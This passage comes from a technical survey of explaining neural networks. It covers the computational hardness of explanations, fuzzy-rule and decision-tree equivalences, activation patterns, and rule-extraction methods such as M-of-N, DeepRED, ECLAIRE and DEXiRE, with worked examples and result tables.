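Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees. The fast algorithm by Izza and colleagues solves an easier problem. It removes redundant conditions, but a set with nothing left to remove is not always the smallest. Suppose a tree approves a loan for anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both a job and savings, and it tests for the job and the savings first. An applicant with all three follows the path "job, savings". Neither condition is redundant, yet the guarantor alone would have been enough. For a single neuron, one can find the smallest reason by ranking the features by how strongly each supports the output and taking them from the top until they are sufficient.

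Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow and deep networks. The classes in the table show no difference between them, because a few layers are enough to make every question hard. A finer analysis showed that the minimum change problem is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This result depends on another unproven assumption about complexity classes and on a limit on the number of digits in each weight.

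### Later results and their limits

Recent work traces some of the difficulty to interactions between features. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results, so features never interact. Finding its smallest sufficient reason takes a modest number of calls to a verification program, which checks whether any input within given limits would change the output. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that this advantage disappears once the small networks can take a few features at a time. The problem is then as hard as for an unrestricted network, and the number of calls grows exponentially in the worst case.

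Accepting an approximate answer does not make the search easier in the worst case either. Many programs search for counterfactuals by minimising a penalty that combines the distance from the desired output with the size of the changes to the input. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and yes-or-no inputs can guarantee a penalty within even an exponentially large factor of the lowest possible one.

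Some global questions are easier to answer than local ones. Suppose a bank has a list of past loan applications and wants a set of features that largely determines its network's decisions. Two applications that match on those features, the first picked at random from the list and the second picked at random from those that match it, should get the same decision at least 95% of the time. The method in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) starts with all the features and repeatedly drops the one that matters least, until any further removal would bring the figure below 95%. This takes polynomial time for any model that runs quickly, including a neural network.

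The method works because adding a feature never lowers the average over the whole list. So if the bank cannot drop any single feature, it cannot drop any group of features either. For one applicant, however, adding a feature can lower the figure, and the corresponding problem is NP-hard. The global result applies only to the applications on the list, and it shows which features matter but not which values lead to a refusal.

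The hardness results all describe the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no fast method works for every network, but the networks people actually train may be easier to explain. The alarm network, for example, is in the "hard" class, yet anyone can explain it. Artelt and colleagues note that quick approximate methods often find useful counterfactuals, though without guarantees, and they recommend more study of average cases. They also point out that most of the theory assumes yes-or-no or other discrete inputs, so much less is known about continuous inputs such as sensor readings.

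"Polynomial time" is relative to the size of the model. For example, one function of 20 yes-or-no inputs outputs "yes" when an odd number of them are "yes". Flipping any input flips the output, so a tree has to test all 20 inputs on every path and needs 2²⁰ leaves, more than a million. A network can compute the same function with 20 hidden neurons. Most people would rather study the network, even though the tree belongs to the easier class.

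A fast answer is also not necessarily meaningful. If the inputs are pixels, the smallest sufficient reason is just a set of pixels. Barceló and colleagues showed that the common belief that decision trees are easier to interpret than neural networks has a mathematical counterpart, which holds for all four of their questions. They do not present their measure as the definitive notion of interpretability.

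### Networks as fuzzy rules

Some researchers have argued that the label is wrong. In *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997) wrote that, with their interpretation, networks "will no longer be seen as black boxes". They showed that certain networks are equivalent to systems of fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be true to any degree between 0 and 1.

Their construction applies to networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns a weighted sum z into a number between 0 and 1, and it reaches 0.9 when z is about 2.2. The activation can therefore serve as the degree of truth of the statement "z is greater than about 2.2". Suppose a hidden neuron computes σ(4x₁ − 2x₂) and has a weight of 3 on the output. It becomes the rule

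IF 4x₁ − 2x₂ is greater than about 2.2 THEN output = 3

The fuzzy system multiplies each rule's conclusion by the degree to which its condition is true, then adds up the results. The network does the same calculation, with output weights as the conclusions and activations as the degrees of truth, so the fidelity is 100%.

A condition about 4x₁ − 2x₂ is not very readable, so Benítez and colleagues split it into one condition per input. In the example, these are "x₁ is greater than about 0.55" and "x₂ is less than about −1.1". An ordinary "and" or "or" between them would change the result. The connective that preserves it, which they called "interactive or", combines degrees of truth p and q into

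pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

If x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the first condition is true to degree 0.982 and the second to degree 0.119. The formula combines them into exactly the neuron's activation, σ(2) ≈ 0.88. Two degrees above 0.5 combine into a higher degree than either, two below 0.5 combine into a lower one, and a degree of 0.5 has no effect.

Translating each hidden neuron into a rule may make a network easier to understand if it has three hidden neurons and familiar inputs. A reader can then read each neuron as a sentence, which is a step towards what Lipton calls decomposability. But every rule applies to every input to some degree, so the reader has to add up all the rules to explain a decision. The rules also use an unfamiliar connective, and a network with 500 hidden neurons produces 500 rules.

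The complexity results suggest a more general objection, that translating a network into these rules cannot make the hard questions easier because the rules keep the whole calculation. The translation is fast, so a fast method for explaining every such set of rules would also be a fast method for explaining the networks. Barceló and colleagues proved their results for ReLU networks, not sigmoid ones, but the objection applies to any neuron-by-neuron translation.

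Other equivalences have similar drawbacks. Kolman and Margaliot (2005), in *Are artificial neural networks white boxes?*, proved that a standard feedforward network is equivalent to another kind of fuzzy rule base, and used this to extract knowledge from networks and to build knowledge into them. Their rules have more conventional conditions, joined by "and", but there is one rule for every combination of high and low values of the hidden neurons, so ten hidden neurons give 1,024 rules and thirty give more than a billion.

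Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026), in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, proved a corresponding result for ReLU networks with rational weights and biases. Once values are rescaled to between 0 and 1, these networks can express exactly what the formulas of a certain fuzzy logic can. The logic has a constant for every rational number between 0 and 1, and these constants serve as the weights and biases.

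The alarm network has a simple translation into this logic. The statement "a implies b" is completely true when b is at least as high as a, and otherwise true to the degree 1 − a + b. Its negation is therefore true to the degree max(0, a − b), which is the activation of the alarm's first hidden neuron. The second neuron is the negation of "b implies a". Together they give the degree to which a and b are not equivalent, and the alarm sounds when that degree is more than one half. This is a good explanation of the network, but it is short only because the network has two hidden neurons and weights of 1 and −1. A formula for the digit-reading network would have to account for 79,510 weights and biases, few of them round numbers, and would be no easier to read than the list of weights.

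## Turning activations into true-or-false conditions

The fuzzy translations preserve all of the network's arithmetic by treating every activation as a degree of truth. Methods that extract ordinary logical rules discard part of it, because they replace an activation such as 0.7 with a condition that is either true or false, such as "neuron 5 is on" or "neuron 5 is above 0.5". Some papers call these conditions hidden predicates. Rules then combine them with "and", "or" and "not". If the conditions are poorly chosen, rules built from them may be unable to reproduce the network's decisions.

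### On or off

The simplest condition for a ReLU neuron is that its activation is above zero. It needs no tuning, because ReLU already has a break at zero. The activation pattern of an input lists these states for a chosen group of neurons, with 1 for on and 0 for off. For the two-sensor alarm, the patterns look like this:

| a | b | h1 | h2 | Pattern | h1 > 0.5 or h2 > 0.5 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
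| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | (1, 0) | true | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | (1, 0) | false | no |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | (0, 1) | true | yes |

The first two rows have the same pattern, but only the first triggers the alarm, so no rule based only on on/off states can distinguish them. If every pair of readings is equally likely, most pairs with either pattern don't trigger the alarm, so the best on/off rule is "never alarm", which is useless. The condition "h1 above 0.5 or h2 above 0.5", from the earlier example of layer-by-layer extraction, reproduces the decision exactly.

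If the network had another layer with a neuron that computed ReLU(h1 + h2 − 0.5), a single on/off condition would be enough, because that neuron would be on exactly when the alarm sounds. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025), a paper on a tool that infers rules from activations, recommends using layers near the output because they typically contain the logic relevant to the decision. However, a condition on a late neuron is harder to translate back into inputs.

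### The pattern of a class

An activation pattern for one input describes one decision. To describe a whole class, *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines the activation patterns of the class's inputs. A neuron counts as on for the class if at least a set share of those inputs, such as 95%, turn it on, and as off if at least that share leave it off. Otherwise its state is unspecified.

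Two inputs with the patterns (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0) differ only in the second neuron, so their joint pattern is (1, \*, 1, 0), where the asterisk means that neuron can be on or off. A third input with the pattern (0, 0, 1, 0) does not match the joint pattern because its first neuron is off.

If the vote had to be unanimous, a single odd input could open a neuron, and in a large class most neurons might end up open. But the exceptions allowed for each neuron can add up. If a class pattern fixes ten neurons, each with 5% exceptions, and no input is an exception for more than one neuron, then half of the class doesn't match the full pattern.

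Geng and colleagues computed such patterns for a small network that identifies three species of iris from four measurements. In its second hidden layer, which has 12 neurons, the pattern for *setosa* fixes every neuron, seven on and five off. The pattern for *versicolor* fixes only six. Three of these are on, but each is also on for one of the other species, so no single neuron is a marker for *versicolor* alone. A rule for *versicolor* must therefore use combinations of neurons, or the absence of signs of the other two species.

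The alarm is a worse case because its pattern contains no information. Half of all alarms activate h1 and the other half activate h2, so the pattern for the class "alarm" is (\*, \*). The same can happen to any class that covers two quite different situations.

### Choosing a threshold

When on/off is too coarse, a condition needs a threshold other than zero. Geng and colleagues choose one for each neuron by maximising what they call purity:

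Purity(t) = share of the class with activation ≥ t + share of all other inputs with activation < t

A purity of 2 means the threshold separates the class perfectly. At t = 0 the purity is always 1, because every ReLU activation is at least zero.

Suppose we have ten pairs of readings, four of which set off the alarm. For those four, h1 is 0.7, 0.6, 0 and 0, with the two zeros coming from alarms caused by a high b. For the six silent pairs, h1 is 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. At t = 0.5, two of the four alarm pairs reach the threshold and all six silent pairs stay below it, so the purity is 2/4 + 6/6 = 1.5. At t = 0.15, two silent pairs also reach the threshold, and the purity falls to 2/4 + 4/6 ≈ 1.17.

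NeuroLogic tries evenly spaced thresholds between zero and the neuron's mean activation for the class. Here that mean is 1.3/4 = 0.325, so the search stops before reaching 0.5, and the best purity it can find is 2/4 + 5/6 ≈ 1.33. The search works well for neurons whose activation is high for nearly all of a class, but h1 is zero for half of the alarms. If "alarm because a is higher" were a separate class, the mean would be 0.65 and the search could reach 0.5, where the purity is 2.

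Purity also gives the class and everything outside it equal weight, however rare the class is. If we treat the disease test from the Bayesian network example as a threshold, its purity is 0.90 + 0.95 = 1.85, yet only 15% of the people who test positive are ill.

A decision-tree program can also choose the thresholds, as in Prophecy. This tool records the activations in one layer for many inputs, labels each record with the network's output (or with whether that output was correct), and trains a tree on these records. Each test in the tree compares one neuron with a threshold, and each path to a leaf whose records all have the same label becomes a rule. On the ten pairs, the tree could first split h1 somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, which isolates two of the alarms, and then split h2 to find the other two. The tree can handle a class that arises in two ways because the second test applies only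 to the records left over from the first.

But thresholds learned from data are as imprecise as those from input-output extraction, even when the data come from inside the network. In the alarm, the output bias gives the exact threshold only because the two hidden neurons are never on together. If both could be on at once, the decision would depend on their sum, and no pair of separate thresholds would reproduce it exactly.

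### Clustering

Several rule-extraction methods of the 1990s, including NeuroRule, grouped each neuron's activations into clusters of similar values and treated each cluster as a single value. If neuron h1 took the values 0, 0.05, 0.45, 0.55, 0.9 and 0.95, clustering might produce low, middle and high groups. The rules could then use conditions such as "h1 is in the high group".

Clustering allows more than two states per neuron, but it groups activations only by how close they are to each other. The middle group here contains both 0.45, for which the alarm stays silent, and 0.55, for which it sounds. Smaller groups would separate them but create more combinations to examine. Five groups for each of ten neurons give almost ten million combinations. Clustering works best when activations fall in bunches with wide gaps between them, which is the assumption of few distinct values that El Mekkaoui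 and colleagues pointed out.

### Why a full pattern fixes a linear function

Recording only whether each neuron is on or off discards the size of its activation. But if we know the state of *every* hidden neuron, we can calculate the sizes from the input with a single linear formula.

A ReLU neuron multiplies its total by 1 when it is on and by 0 when it is off. For a given pattern these multipliers are constants, so the layers combine into one, just as they would if the network had no ReLU at all. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, write the multipliers as a table D with the pattern on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. For a network with one hidden layer, this gives

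z = (xW₁ + b₁)DW₂ + b₂ = x(W₁DW₂) + (b₁DW₂ + b₂)

The first bracket on the right is a list of weights on the inputs, and the second is a constant. For the alarm, the pattern (1, 0) gives a − b − 0.5 and the pattern (0, 1) gives b − a − 0.5. The same multiplication works for a deeper network, which has one such table per layer.

The inputs that share a pattern form a convex region with flat sides, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the region. Each first-layer neuron switches on or off at a flat boundary. Where the first layer's states don't change, the second layer's totals are also linear in the inputs, so its boundaries are flat there too. The same reasoning applies to each later layer.

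Sudjianto and colleagues work through an example with two inputs, two neurons in the first hidden layer and four in the second. The first layer divides the square of possible inputs into four parts. The second layer divides these into 11, 5, 5 and 1 regions, 22 in total. Six neurons could in principle produce 2⁶ = 64 activation patterns, so 42 of them never occur.

The pattern determines the formula for the score, but it does not always determine the decision. In the region a > b, the alarm's formula is a − b − 0.5, which is positive for some readings and negative for others, so one also has to evaluate the formula to find the output.

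### The network as a decision tree

These regions make it possible to rewrite a ReLU network as a decision tree. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) describes a tree in which each level tests whether one neuron's weighted sum of the inputs is above zero. The weights in each test depend on the results of earlier tests. Each leaf contains the linear formula for its activation pattern. The tree gives exactly the same output as the network for every input.

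For the alarm, the root tests a − b > 0, the test for h1. Both branches then test b − a > 0, the test for h2. This gives four leaves, but a − b and b − a cannot both be positive, so one leaf can be removed. The remaining three have the formulas a − b − 0.5, b − a − 0.5 and, for equal readings, −0.5.

In Aytekin's smallest experiment, a network with four hidden neurons learned to approximate y = x² from values of x between −2.5 and 2.5. (Its neurons use a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative totals by 0.3 instead of setting them to zero, which also gives two linear pieces per neuron.) The full tree has 16 leaves. Many of its tests are redundant, such as checking whether x is below 0.32 when it is already known to be below −1.16. Removing them leaves five:

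| Range of x | Output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This is a complete, readable description of the network, and it reveals faults that would be hard to find in the weights. The ranges are not symmetric around zero, so the network does not reproduce the symmetry of x². Near x = 0.11 the output is about −0.23, although no square is negative. The last formula applies however large x gets, so at x = 10 the network outputs about 32 instead of 100.

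The construction also works for convolutional networks, which process images, and recurrent networks, which process sequences. Aytekin applies it to smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid by treating them as having infinitely many linear pieces. The resulting tree is infinitely wide, which Aytekin concedes might not be useful.

### How the tree grows

Each neuron doubles the number of possible patterns, so n hidden neurons allow up to 2ⁿ leaves. A first layer of 64 neurons alone allows up to 2⁶⁴ leaves, about 18 billion billion. In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee take advantage of this by using M neurons to represent a tree with 2^M leaves. The network can be much smaller than the tree because its leaves share weights, and writing out the tree removes that sharing.

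The practical remedy is to build only the branches that real data reach. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) did this for nine networks, and the trees performed exactly as well as the networks. Eight of the networks had 12 hidden neurons, and their trees had between 39 and 398 nodes. The ninth had 96 hidden neurons and predicted the type of forest on a patch of land from 54 features. Its tree had 7,638,684 nodes, about 13 for every example in the dataset.

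Monke and colleagues estimate from measurements on smaller networks that their algorithm would convert a network with 10,000 hidden neurons in 3 to 30 minutes, using 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. An earlier exact algorithm would need far longer than the age of the universe. Their algorithm is faster because it leaves out branches for patterns that the data did not contain. When a new input produces such a pattern, the tree has no path for it, and someone has to go back to the original network to add one. Removing only the branches that no input can reach would avoid this, but it takes much more time and memory.

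Even a small tree of this kind is hard to read if the network has many inputs. Its tests are oblique, meaning that they combine inputs, as in a − b > 0, and a single test in the forest tree can combine all 54 features. Monke and colleagues call such trees "too complex to understand" and use them to calculate feature scores instead. The tree describes the network exactly, but people can't read either one, except in cases like x², where there is only one input and each test is a simple comparison.

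### How many patterns occur in practice

The limit of 2ⁿ is far above what networks with few inputs reach. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied the average number of regions in networks with random weights. With N neurons and d inputs, where N is at least d, they proved that the average per unit of input volume is at most

(TN)ᵈ / d!

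where T is a constant that depends on how the weights and biases are distributed. The depth of the network does not appear in the formula. In their experiments, the total number of regions started close to Nᵈ/d!. For 96 neurons and two inputs that is 96²/2 = 4,608, compared with 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) conceivable patterns. Training changed the number by no more than a small factor, even when the network had to memorise random labels.

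This is less reassuring for networks with many inputs. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, more than the 96 neurons, so the proven limit is again 2⁹⁶. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions for digit networks only along lines and flat slices through the space of images, where the counts stayed low.

A more useful comparison for rule extraction is between the number of patterns and the number of examples. Sudjianto and colleagues trained networks with 160 hidden neurons on three datasets and counted the patterns that occurred in the training data:

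| Data | Inputs | Training examples | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy wave | 1 | 1,600 | 64 |
| Two noisy circles | 2 | 1,600 | 530 |
| Credit applications | 35 | about 7,900 | 7,423 |

In the credit network, almost every applicant had a unique activation pattern. About 98% of the regions contained a single applicant or only applicants with the same outcome. Sudjianto and colleagues consider the linear formulas for such small regions unreliable. They propose merging these regions with neighbouring ones, which makes the description shorter but no longer exact.

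*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) reports the same result for image classifiers. After training, almost every region contained at most one training image. A rule that listed the state of every neuron would therefore have a support of about one and would not apply to other images.

The on/off patterns still carry a lot of information about the class. Exact matches are rare, but images of the same class had similar patterns, with few neurons differing between them. When He and colleagues classified handwritten digits only by finding the most similar patterns, they got between 98.6% and 99.5% right, depending on the network. A rule can therefore cover many inputs if it uses only some of the neurons that match across a class and lets the rest be on or off.

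## Extracting rules layer by layer or from outputs alone

The oldest layer-by-layer methods made a similar selection for one neuron at a time, looking for small sets of inputs that switch the neuron on regardless of its other inputs. Input-output methods ignore the neurons and use the network only to label examples.

### Searching for sufficient inputs

The search is simplest if every activation is close to 0 or 1, as it is for sigmoid neurons with a steep curve. Each connection then contributes either its whole weight or nothing. A neuron is on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than its threshold, which is the negative of its bias.

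Take a neuron with four inputs, A, B, C and D, whose weights are 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 0.1, and a threshold of 3.5. No single input is enough. Among the pairs, A and B give 4.0, A and C give 4.1, and B and C give 3.9, but a pair that includes D gives at most 2.2. Every larger set contains one of the three successful pairs, so the search can ignore it. That leaves three rules:

IF A AND B THEN the neuron is on

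IF A AND C THEN the neuron is on

IF B AND C THEN the neuron is on

Negative weights require a second stage. Suppose the neuron has a fifth input, E, with a weight of −1. If E is on, A and B total only 3.0, so each of the three rules needs the extra condition "not E". A, B and C total 5.0 even with E on, which gives a fourth rule without that condition.

This kind of search is the basis of KT, an algorithm LiMin Fu developed in the early 1990s. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) calls such methods "subset" algorithms. Their main problem is that n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets, so each extra input doubles the number to check.

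A better search does not always help, because the list of rules can be enormous. If a neuron has 20 inputs of equal weight and fires when any ten are active, there are 184,756 sets of ten, and none of the resulting rules is redundant. One early program capped the number of conditions in a rule, but for one problem that Towell and Shavlik studied, the lowest safe cap could still have required checking more than 100,000 sets. Their own version of the subset search capped the number of rules instead, which made the result less exact.

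### The M-of-N method

The three rules for the example neuron have an obvious pattern, since they all amount to "at least 2 of A, B and C". Towell and Shavlik designed a method that looks for rules of this form directly. It has six steps:

1. **Group the weights.** The program repeatedly merges the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. In the example, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 form one group, and 0.1 stays alone.
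2. **Average each group.** A, B and C now all have a weight of 2.0.
3. **Remove groups that make no difference.** A, B and C can contribute 0, 2, 4 or 6. Adding D's 0.1 never moves one of these totals across 3.5, so D goes. A further check removes any group that the neuron never needs for a training example.
4. **Retrain the biases.** The earlier steps can change when a neuron switches on, so the program adjusts the biases while the weights stay fixed. The example does not need this.
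5. **Write the rule.** The neuron is on if 2.0 × (how many of A, B and C are on) is greater than 3.5.
6. **Simplify.** Since 3.5 / 2.0 = 1.75, the rule becomes "at least 2 of A, B, C".

For on/off inputs, this rule matches the original neuron in all 16 cases. When several groups remain, step 6 may produce more than one rule. For example, suppose four inputs each have a weight of 5.1, three each have a weight of 3.5, and the threshold is 10. The neuron is on if at least two of the first group are on, if one of the first group and two of the second are on, or if all three of the second group are on. If the program would need more than five such rules, it keeps the weighted sum instead.

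The method's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections per neuron, rather than exponentially. But it works best on networks whose weights already fall into groups. Towell and Shavlik got such networks with KBANN, a program that turned a rough set of expert rules into a network, with a neuron for each conclusion, and then trained it on examples. The extracted rules were a corrected version of the originals, and each neuron kept the name of the conclusion it had started with. Keeping the names assumes that training does not change what a neuron stands for. Towell and Shavlik found that this was usually true in their networks, but an ordinary network has no names to start from.

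### The DNA experiments

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. They had 106 sequences of 57 letters each, half of them promoters. With four inputs per letter, the network had 228 inputs and about 3,000 connections. The 14 rules they took from the biological literature recognised none of the promoters. The second problem was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a DNA sequence that a cell keeps and those it cuts out when making a protein. They used 1,000 examples and 21 textbook rules, which were right 61% of the time.

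| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of M-of-N rules | 99% | 93% |
| Fidelity of subset rules | 87% | 86% |
| Number of subset rules | 322 | 364 |
| Conditions in subset rules | 1,582 | 1,072 |

The M-of-N method produced fewer rules than the experts' original sets, if each M-of-N rule counts as one before simplification. On new sequences, its rules were about as accurate as the networks, while the subset rules were significantly less accurate. For promoters, the M-of-N rules were also more accurate than those from C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees directly from examples. For splice junctions, the difference in accuracy was not significant.

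The fidelity figures are less impressive than they look, because they come from the training examples, most of which the networks got right. Where a network was wrong, the M-of-N rules gave the same answer as the network only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. The rules would therefore be of little use for finding out why a network makes its mistakes.

### Eliminating the hidden neurons

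Hongjun Lu, Rudy Setiono and Huan Liu introduced NeuroRule in 1995. It removed as many connections as possible, retraining the network along the way, and then clustered the activations of the remaining hidden neurons. One set of rules linked combinations of clusters to outputs, and another linked inputs to clusters. Substituting the second set into the first gave rules that linked inputs directly to outputs. NeuroRule didn't need expert rules to start from or activations close to 0 or 1, but it was practical only if pruning left few connections. Its rules also described the pruned network, not the original one.

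CRED, a later method for networks with one hidden layer, used decision trees instead of clusters. The first tree predicts the output from the hidden activations and sets its own thresholds. For each condition in that tree, such as "h1 > 0.5", another tree uses the inputs to predict whether it holds. DeepRED extended this to any number of hidden layers by working backward from the output, one layer at a time.

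Substitution makes DeepRED computationally demanding. Suppose a rule has two conditions, "h1 > 0.5 AND h2 ≤ 0.3". If the tree for the first condition gives three rules about the previous layer and the tree for the second gives four, any of the three can combine with any of the four, so one rule becomes 12. If each of these 12 has four conditions, and each condition has three rules in the layer before, each becomes 3⁴ = 81 rules, for a total of 972. Pruning can remove some of them, but the number still grows exponentially with depth.

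*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, a method that avoids this multiplication by replacing the whole "if" part of a rule at once. In the example, it labels each training example by whether it satisfies "h1 > 0.5 AND h2 ≤ 0.3", then trains a single tree to predict this label from the inputs. If that tree has five paths to "true", the rule becomes five rules. ECLAIRE does this separately for every hidden layer, going straight to the inputs each time, and pools the resulting rules. When several rules apply to an input, ECLAIRE decides by a vote among them. With the tree program C5.0, the running time grows at most in proportion to the number of layers, the width of the widest layer, and the cube of the number of training examples.

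They compared ECLAIRE with a version of DeepRED and with an input-output method that trained C5.0 on the network's answers. The table gives the fidelity on new examples, with the average number of rules in brackets:

| Task | Input-output tree | DeepRED | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with extra features | 53.0% (1) | 88.1% (9,150) | 91.4% (87) |
| Breast cancer, receptor subtype | 93.0% (22) | 92.3% (4,141) | 94.7% (48) |
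| Breast cancer, tissue subtype | 89.3% (13) | 89.3% (599) | 89.4% (30) |
| Particle physics, MAGIC | 85.4% (58) | 81.0% (5,143) | 87.4% (396) |
| Particle physics, MiniBooNE | 94.1% (151) | 86.4% (263) | 94.6% (1,485) |
| Letter recognition | 60.3% (468) | 4.1% (16,203) | 55.7% (1,219) |

DeepRED produces many rules, and the number varies widely between runs. For XOR, the standard deviation across five runs was about 16,000 rules, greater than the average. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication, which magnifies small differences between trees. On the larger datasets, most settings of DeepRED ran past the researchers' six-hour limit. The researchers had to prune its trees so heavily that it did hardly better than guessing on the letters dataset, which has 26 classes.

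ECLAIRE clearly improves on DeepRED, but its advantage over the input-output tree is much smaller. On four of the six tasks the two are within about two percentage points of each other, and the input-output tree always has fewer rules. On letters it also has the higher fidelity. (The tissue subtype task can hardly distinguish the methods. About 91% of its examples belong to one class, so a single rule that always names that class would probably do about as well.)

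XOR is the exception, and it shows how the hidden layers can help. The data had ten features between 0 and 1, and the label depended only on whether exactly one of the first two was above 0.5. A tree program picks one test at a time, and no single test on these features helps to predict the label, so the program couldn't find a useful first test from inputs and outputs alone. The network's hidden neurons had already combined the two features. If a hidden condition corresponds to something like "the first is high and the second is low", an ordinary tree can find it, because testing the first feature helps to predict whether the condition holds.

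### Binarizing the network

Contreras, Marini and colleagues (2022), in *A DEXiRE for Extracting Propositional Rules from Neural Networks via Binarization*, try to shorten the rules by simplifying the neurons first. Their tool, DEXiRE, copies the network, replaces the copy's activation functions with ones that push activations towards −1 or 1, and retrains it. It then finds the neurons that most often have a particular value for each class and builds logical rules from them. For the first hidden layer, it learns rules about the inputs and substitutes them into the other rules. A coverage threshold removes conditions that hold for too few examples of a class.

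Their results for ECLAIRE and DEXiRE on six small datasets are as follows, with ECLAIRE's figure first in each pair:

| Dataset | Conditions in rule set | Fidelity | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 6.4 / 4.8 | 93% / 90% | 471 / 178 |
| Banknotes | 13.8 / 13.8 | 95% / 95% | 213 / 212 |
| Diabetes | 11.8 / 8.4 | 86% / 90% | 381 / 232 |
| Digits | 81.0 / 44.8 | 81% / 79% | 9,200 / 490 |
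| Iris | 5.6 / 4.0 | 89% / 95% | 177 / 0.9 |
| Wine | 3.2 / 4.0 | 84% / 87% | 249 / 209 |

DEXiRE's rules are shorter than ECLAIRE's on four datasets, the same length on one and longer on one. DEXiRE is never slower, and on digits it is almost 19 times as fast. The digits row uses a coverage threshold of 25%. At the default of 60%, the rules had 37.6 conditions, but their accuracy fell to 44%. Contreras and colleagues claim up to 74% fewer conditions than ECLAIRE, but the largest reduction in their table is 54%, which comes from the 60% threshold on digits.

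The fidelity figures compare the rules with the original network, but the activation patterns come from the retrained copy. When DEXiRE finds that a neuron in the copy is usually on for genuine banknotes, the corresponding neuron in the original may behave differently, because retraining can change what a neuron responds to.

### Which layers have short rules

All these methods assume that simple rules can describe a hidden neuron. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) tested this by looking for M-of-N rules at each layer separately. It took each layer's inputs from the network itself, so mistakes in the rules for one layer could not affect the next.

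For each neuron, their program chooses thresholds, ranks the inputs by the size of their weights, and tries every M-of-N rule that uses the top N inputs. This takes about n² attempts for n inputs, where trying all subsets would take 2ⁿ. It then picks the rule with the lowest value of

error + β × complexity

where a higher β favours simpler rules. The complexity depends on how many conditions the rule would contain if someone wrote out every combination. "At least 2 of 3" has three combinations of two conditions each, so six in total. Complexity is the logarithm of this number divided by the logarithm of the highest number possible for that many inputs. For a layer with 128 inputs, a 2-of-3 rule scores 0.02 and a 3-of-9 rule scores 0.06.

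The final layer had short and accurate rules in three image classifiers. With a small penalty on complexity, the results were as follows:

| Images | Complexity | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Clothing | 0.06 | 98.8% |

Each of these rules predicts only whether one output neuron is on. About a tenth of the digit images show a 7, so a rule that never predicts a 7 would agree with the network about 90% of the time. Reaching almost 99% agreement with a handful of neurons is still a meaningful improvement.

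In the inner layers, though, Odense and d'Avila Garcez often found no rule that was both accurate and reasonably simple, and the layer just before the final one was the worst. They suspect that this layer has many inputs that individually matter too little to be included in a rule but together matter a lot. Rules were simpler in a network with tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1, than in the same network with ReLU. The search could have missed better rules, because ranking inputs by weight is guaranteed to work only if the inputs vary independently.

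Even the final layer can be hard to describe with rules. In one network, researchers first trained the earlier layers to reconstruct images, then trained the final layer to classify them. The inner layers had simpler rules than those of the ordinary ReLU network, but no rule, however complex, described the final layer accurately. Whether a layer has short rules therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on the layer's position.

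These results are a serious problem for substitution through many layers. In *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks*, Odense (2019) points out that errors in the rules accumulate from layer to layer. If the rules for each of five layers are right for 95% of inputs, and any mistake spoils the final answer, the combined rules are right only about 77% of the time. Odense suggests extracting rules from the final layer only and using other methods, such as heat maps, to show what the neurons in those rules respond to.

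High agreement on ordinary images also does not guarantee agreement on altered ones. Odense and d'Avila Garcez changed 1,000 digit images slightly so that the network misclassified all of them. The most complex final-layer rules still classified 376 correctly. The rules might therefore be a useful defence against such attacks, but they failed to reproduce the network's answer on at least those 376 images.

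### Keeping the layers as a logic program

*xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) also avoids the multiplication, by not substituting at all. It keeps the rules for each layer as separate lines of a program written in answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver works out which statements follow from a set of facts and rules. Like DeepRED, it starts at the last hidden layer, trains a C5.0 tree to predict the output, and then uses the layer before to find rules for each condition in the tree. But it leaves the conditions on hidden neurons in the program, so the program grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

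Their worked example is a network with two hidden layers that learned XOR on inputs of 0 and 1. The extracted program uses only two of its six hidden neurons, which we can call P (in the second layer) and Q (in the first):

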